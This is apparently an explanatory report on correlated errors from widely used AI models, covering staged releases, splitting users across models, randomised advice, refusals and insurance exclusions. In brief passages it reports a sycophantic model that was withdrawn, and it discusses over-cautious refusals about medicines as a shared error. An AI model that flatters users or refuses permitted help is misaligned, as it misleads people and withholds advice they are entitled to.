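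Apple's App Store lets developers spread an update over seven days. Suppose an AI company did the same, and the new version reached 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users on successive days. By the end of the week, the error would have harmed 37,600 people and produced about 38 reports. The alarm would come on the ninth day, when everyone already had the new version, so the staged release would delay the harm but the total would still be 201,000 people.

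To find the error sooner, the company could follow up with people on the new version and a holdout group on the old one, asking both the same questions about what happened after they took the advice. If the company learns of one harmed person in ten, the alarm comes after 610 people instead of 61,000.

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) uses this kind of comparison in a rule for choosing the size of each stage. The company sets a budget (the most harm it will accept compared with the old version) and a maximum chance of exceeding it. It divides that chance among the stages, so with a 5% chance and five stages, each stage gets about 1%. After each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget is left and how harmful the new version could still be. It then chooses the largest group that keeps the risk within the limit, up to half of all users.

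As a simplified example, suppose the budget is 1,000 people harmed, and the company is 99% sure that the new version harms at most one user in 500. Ignoring chance variation, the first stage can include 500,000 people. If 50 of them are harmed, 950 remain in the budget. If the results then make the company 99% sure that the version harms at most one user in 5,000, the next stage can include 4.75 million people.

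The method works only if the company measures the right outcome soon enough. OpenAI's trial in April 2025 measured whether people liked the answers, so this algorithm would have recommended a larger release. OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. The method also assumes that one user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users have, an assumption that fails in a bank run. And no trial can reveal an error about a voting deadline if nobody asks about voting until months after it ends.

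Releasing slowly also prolongs the harm from errors that the new version fixes. If the new version corrects an error that harms 1,000 people a day, keeping 99% of users on the old version for 30 days harms 29,700 people.

Faster repair helps most after a full release. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. In the example, a one-day repair cuts the total for the full release from 201,000 to 81,000, and three-quarters of the remaining harm happens before the alarm. A company that can already withdraw a model within a day therefore gains more from finding errors sooner than from repairing them faster.

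### Dividing users among several models

If a population divides its questions equally among *k* models, an error in one of them reaches only part of the population. Two randomly chosen users have the same model with a chance of 1/*k*. If ρ is the error correlation between users of the same model, and *c* is the overlap between different models as a share of the overlap within one, then

average correlation = ρ[1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*)*c*]

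With four models and *c* = 0.6, the average correlation falls by 30%, and the standard deviation of the number of people misled falls by 16%. Even an unlimited number of models would lower the correlation by only 40%. A *c* of 0.6 is realistic, since the correlations reported earlier for small models making numerical estimates imply a *c* of 0.65.

People already use different chatbots. If each user in Pew's survey used only one of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, the correlation would be about 21% lower than if everyone used the same model. Moving to four equally popular models would therefore lower it only a little more.

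Dividing users among models can also raise the average harm, because each model's faults must be detected separately. Suppose four models each have a different fault that harms 5,000 people a day, for the same daily total of 20,000 as before. Each fault harms 61,000 people before its alarm and another 35,000 during a one-week repair, so the four together harm 384,000 people, compared with 201,000 for the single model. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm than when they depend on many.

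The models may also differ in accuracy. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, studied this trade-off with models that recommend fertilizer to farms growing cereals in Morocco. Each farm uses one model. The total loss combines the farms' individual errors with a penalty for their combined error, since many farms using too much fertilizer at once can do wider damage. When there are many farms, moving a few of them from the best model to a second, less accurate one reduces the total loss if

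weight of the penalty > (*e*₂ − *e*₁)/[2(*s* − *o*)]

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two models' average squared errors, *s* is the part of *e*₁ that all users of the best model share, and *o* is the covariance between the two models' shared errors. Suppose *e*₁ = 1, *e*₂ = 1.2 and *s* = 0.25. If the shared errors are uncorrelated (*o* = 0), the weight must exceed 0.4. If *o* = 0.15, it must exceed 1, and if *o* reaches 0.25, no weight is large enough.

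Belgaid then looked for the best mix of three models for each of five crop systems, allowing average prediction error to rise by at most 10%. When the models' shared errors were uncorrelated, the best mix reduced the total loss by 11% to 42%. At a correlation of 0.5 the reduction was 1% to 16%, and at 0.95 it almost disappeared. Dividing the farms equally among the three models raised average prediction error by 23% to 99%, while the best mixes kept 57% to 92% of farms on the most accurate model. Belgaid chose the penalty and the correlations for illustration, so the percentages don't predict what farmers would gain.

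### Choosing answers or decisions at random

A single model can also deliberately give different users different advice. Chatbots already choose their words partly at random, but this isn't enough because it doesn't remove fixed errors, as the repeated tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed.

Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to treatment A being better than treatment B, and that probability is correct. If it recommends A to all of a million patients, there is a 30% chance that it misleads everyone, so it misleads 300,000 on average. If it recommends A to 70% of them and B to 30%, it can mislead at most 700,000, but the average rises to 420,000. Splitting the recommendations this way makes sense only if damage rises steeply with the number of people misled. It also means deliberately giving 300,000 patients the treatment that the model rates as worse, which few of them would agree to.

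Users lose much less from randomised advice when the options are about equally good. For example, a chatbot could recommend different exercises to people with back pain, and researchers could compare the results.

The case is stronger when people compete for something scarce. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, follow the philosopher John Broome, who holds that everyone with a claim to a good should have a chance of getting it in proportion to the strength of their claim. They propose a partial lottery. With 100 places, for example, the 50 strongest candidates get one automatically, and the next 100 enter a weighted lottery for the rest. In a simulation where more than two decision-makers each accepted a quarter of the candidates, a partial lottery reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%,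 while reducing the average value of the selections by 2%.

Jain and colleagues also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, where the task was to choose people likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. People selected by every version got a place, and people selected by only some versions entered a lottery. With one type of model, 64.1% of the people chosen this way did stay unemployed that long, compared with 64.3% without a lottery. When the versions disagree about someone, choosing at random apparently loses little real information.

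Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a lottery when some candidates have stronger claims than others, and they argue that giving everyone some chance isn't always fairer. If a fair lottery would give two people chances of 90% and 10%, choosing the first person is closer to those chances than tossing a coin. Jain and colleagues themselves reject lotteries in criminal justice, where the outcome should depend on the facts of each case, not on a comparison with other defendants. The same applies to medical advice, where correct answers aren't scarce.

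Randomising can also fail when the right choice depends on a person's situation. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated 100 research teams, each making 20 yes-or-no decisions about its methods. An AI tool could advise on ten of these. One version recommended the most successful team's choices to everyone, which made the teams' methods about 25% less diverse on average. Another copied a randomly chosen team from the top 10%. This helped when the decisions the tool advised on had little to do with the other ten. When the two sets were closely connected, it had little effect or did harm, because choices that suited one team often didn't suit another.

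A personalised version, which recommended the one change that would help each team most, worked in a wider range of cases. But the simulated tool had access to every team's situation and could calculate the best change exactly. A chatbot has only the user's account of their situation, and it can miss the same thing for every user.

### Training models to fail on different people

*Monoculture Robust Learning* examines whether a developer with only one set of training data can produce several accurate models that are rarely all wrong about the same person. If a single trained model has probability *q* of being wrong about someone, *k* models trained on separate data will all be wrong about that person with probability *q*ᵏ. For *q* = 5% and three models, that is 1 in 8,000.

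The paper proves a weaker guarantee for models trained on the same data. It requires a training method that makes some random choices but is replicable, meaning that if the random choices stay the same, new data rarely change the prediction for a given person. If the chance of a change is at most *r*, and *q* is below 50%, then

chance that all *k* models are wrong ≤ (2*q* + √*r*)ᵏ

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √*r* of the data sets the developer might have drawn. With *q* = 5% and *r* = 1%, the limit for three models is 0.8%, and it applies to at least 90% of data sets. The limit shrinks exponentially as the number of models grows, as long as the random choices are independent across models.

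Guaranteeing replicability takes a lot of data, because the amount needed grows roughly with 1/*r*². The paper therefore recommends giving each model a separate part of a larger data set unless the developer needs replicability for another reason. In some cases, the rate at which two models trained on separate halves of the data are both wrong is lower than the proven worst-case error rate of one model trained on all of it.

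The paper also proves that no training method can always make up for missing data. Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to a group that the model can learn about only from examples. A random sample of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and all the models trained on it may then make the same mistake. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 requires a sample of about 69,000. In the worst case, the amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the permitted chance that all the models fail.

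Sharing a base model also limits how much adding more models helps. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that makes every model built on it wrong about a certain person. However many models share a base, the chance that all of them are wrong is at least 10%. If three models are built on separate base models and blind spots occur independently, the chance that all three have the blind spot is 0.1%.

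These results cover yes-or-no classifications, not written advice. They help a chatbot user only if the user sees several answers or the company compares several before responding.

### Warnings, referrals and refusals

A company could run two models on each question and withhold the answer when they disagree. In the earlier example, two models each got 800 of 1,000 questions right and gave the same answer to 810, of which 90 were wrong. Withholding the other 190 answers would reduce the number of wrong answers from 200 to 90, but it would also withhold 80 right ones. The 90 errors that the models share would still reach users, and dividing users among the models can't prevent those either.

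Stating uncertainty limits harm by making people less likely to act on an answer. If a warning lowers the share who act from 75% to 50%, it reduces the harm from wrong answers by a third. But if the warning appears on every answer, it also stops a third of the people who would have acted on right ones. The warning therefore has to appear mainly on wrong answers, which is difficult with fixed errors because the model gives the same answer every time. Users may not be cautious on their own, since high stakes did little to deter participants in the UK trial from following advice.

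Referring people to an independent source can prevent harm even when nobody knows the answer is wrong. Suppose the model in the two-medicines example tells everyone to check with a pharmacist first. If 40% do so and the pharmacist corrects 90% of the errors, the number of serious reactions falls from 225 to 144 a week. Pharmacists would have to answer 12,000 extra questions a week, and the benefit would disappear if they used the same model to look up the answer.

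Stricter rules make most sense for irreversible outcomes, because a later repair doesn't help the people already harmed. A simple rule is to answer only if

chance of being wrong < benefit of a right answer/(benefit of a right answer + damage from a wrong one)

If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1%. To apply this rule, the developer needs the error rate for the type of question being asked, not an overall accuracy score.

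Refusing to answer can also do harm. In the NOHARM medical test, doing nothing was riskier than following even the worst model's recommendations. A rule that makes a chatbot too cautious about medicines would also be a shared error, so companies should test refusals as carefully as answers.

### Insurance against many claims at once

Insurance can compensate people and give companies a financial reason to be careful, though it doesn't prevent the first harm. It works best when claims are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that use the same model, and each has a 1% chance per year of a €100,000 claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about €10 million a year and almost never more than €13 million. If all the claims instead come from a single fault that has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the average is still €10 million a year, but the insurer must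 pay €1 billion in the year the fault occurs.

Insurers worry about this second case. In Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, says the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss caused by one company's AI agent, but not a fault at a supplier that causes a thousand losses at once.

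Insurers have responded differently. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its proposed AI exclusions but wanted the option. QBE added limited, capped cover for fines under the EU AI Act. Chubb agreed to insure some AI risks but excluded faults that cause losses for many clients at once, the exclusion aimed most directly at correlated errors.

In January 2026, the analytics company Verisk released three standard exclusions for generative AI through its ISO unit, whose wording forms the basis of roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each one removes from a business's liability insurance:

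| Exclusion | Type of cover | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

If a pharmacy's chatbot gave wrong advice about a medicine, the first exclusion could leave the pharmacy without cover for patients' injuries. The exclusion would apply even if only one patient was hurt, so it removes cover for far more than the correlated losses that insurers fear. These exclusions would make little difference if a wrong tax answer cost each customer €50, because that loss is not one of the listed kinds of harm.

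Nobody yet knows how widely insurers will use the exclusions. Jergler reports that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them by July 2026, but that the effect would become clear only as businesses renewed their policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September, which could lead to disputes over claims. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), the chief executive of the broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could also create confusion.

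An insurer could instead limit its total payment for any one fault. In the example, a limit of €100 million would let it keep covering ordinary claims, but after a shared fault each business would recover only 10% of its loss. The contract would also have to define what counts as one fault. If a sycophantic model gives bad advice about medicines, savings and divorce, the insurer and its clients could disagree about whether that is one fault or three.

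The largest losses may be too big for private insurers. Anthropic acknowledges this in its IPO filing, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic, correlated losses beyond what the private market can absorb. The proposal is based on the Price-Anderson Act, which shares the cost of a nuclear accident between private insurance and a pool funded by reactor operators. CSIS also wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI systems against auditable standards. If those standards covered staged releases, follow-up of users and the time needed to withdraw a model, insurers could charge careful companies less.
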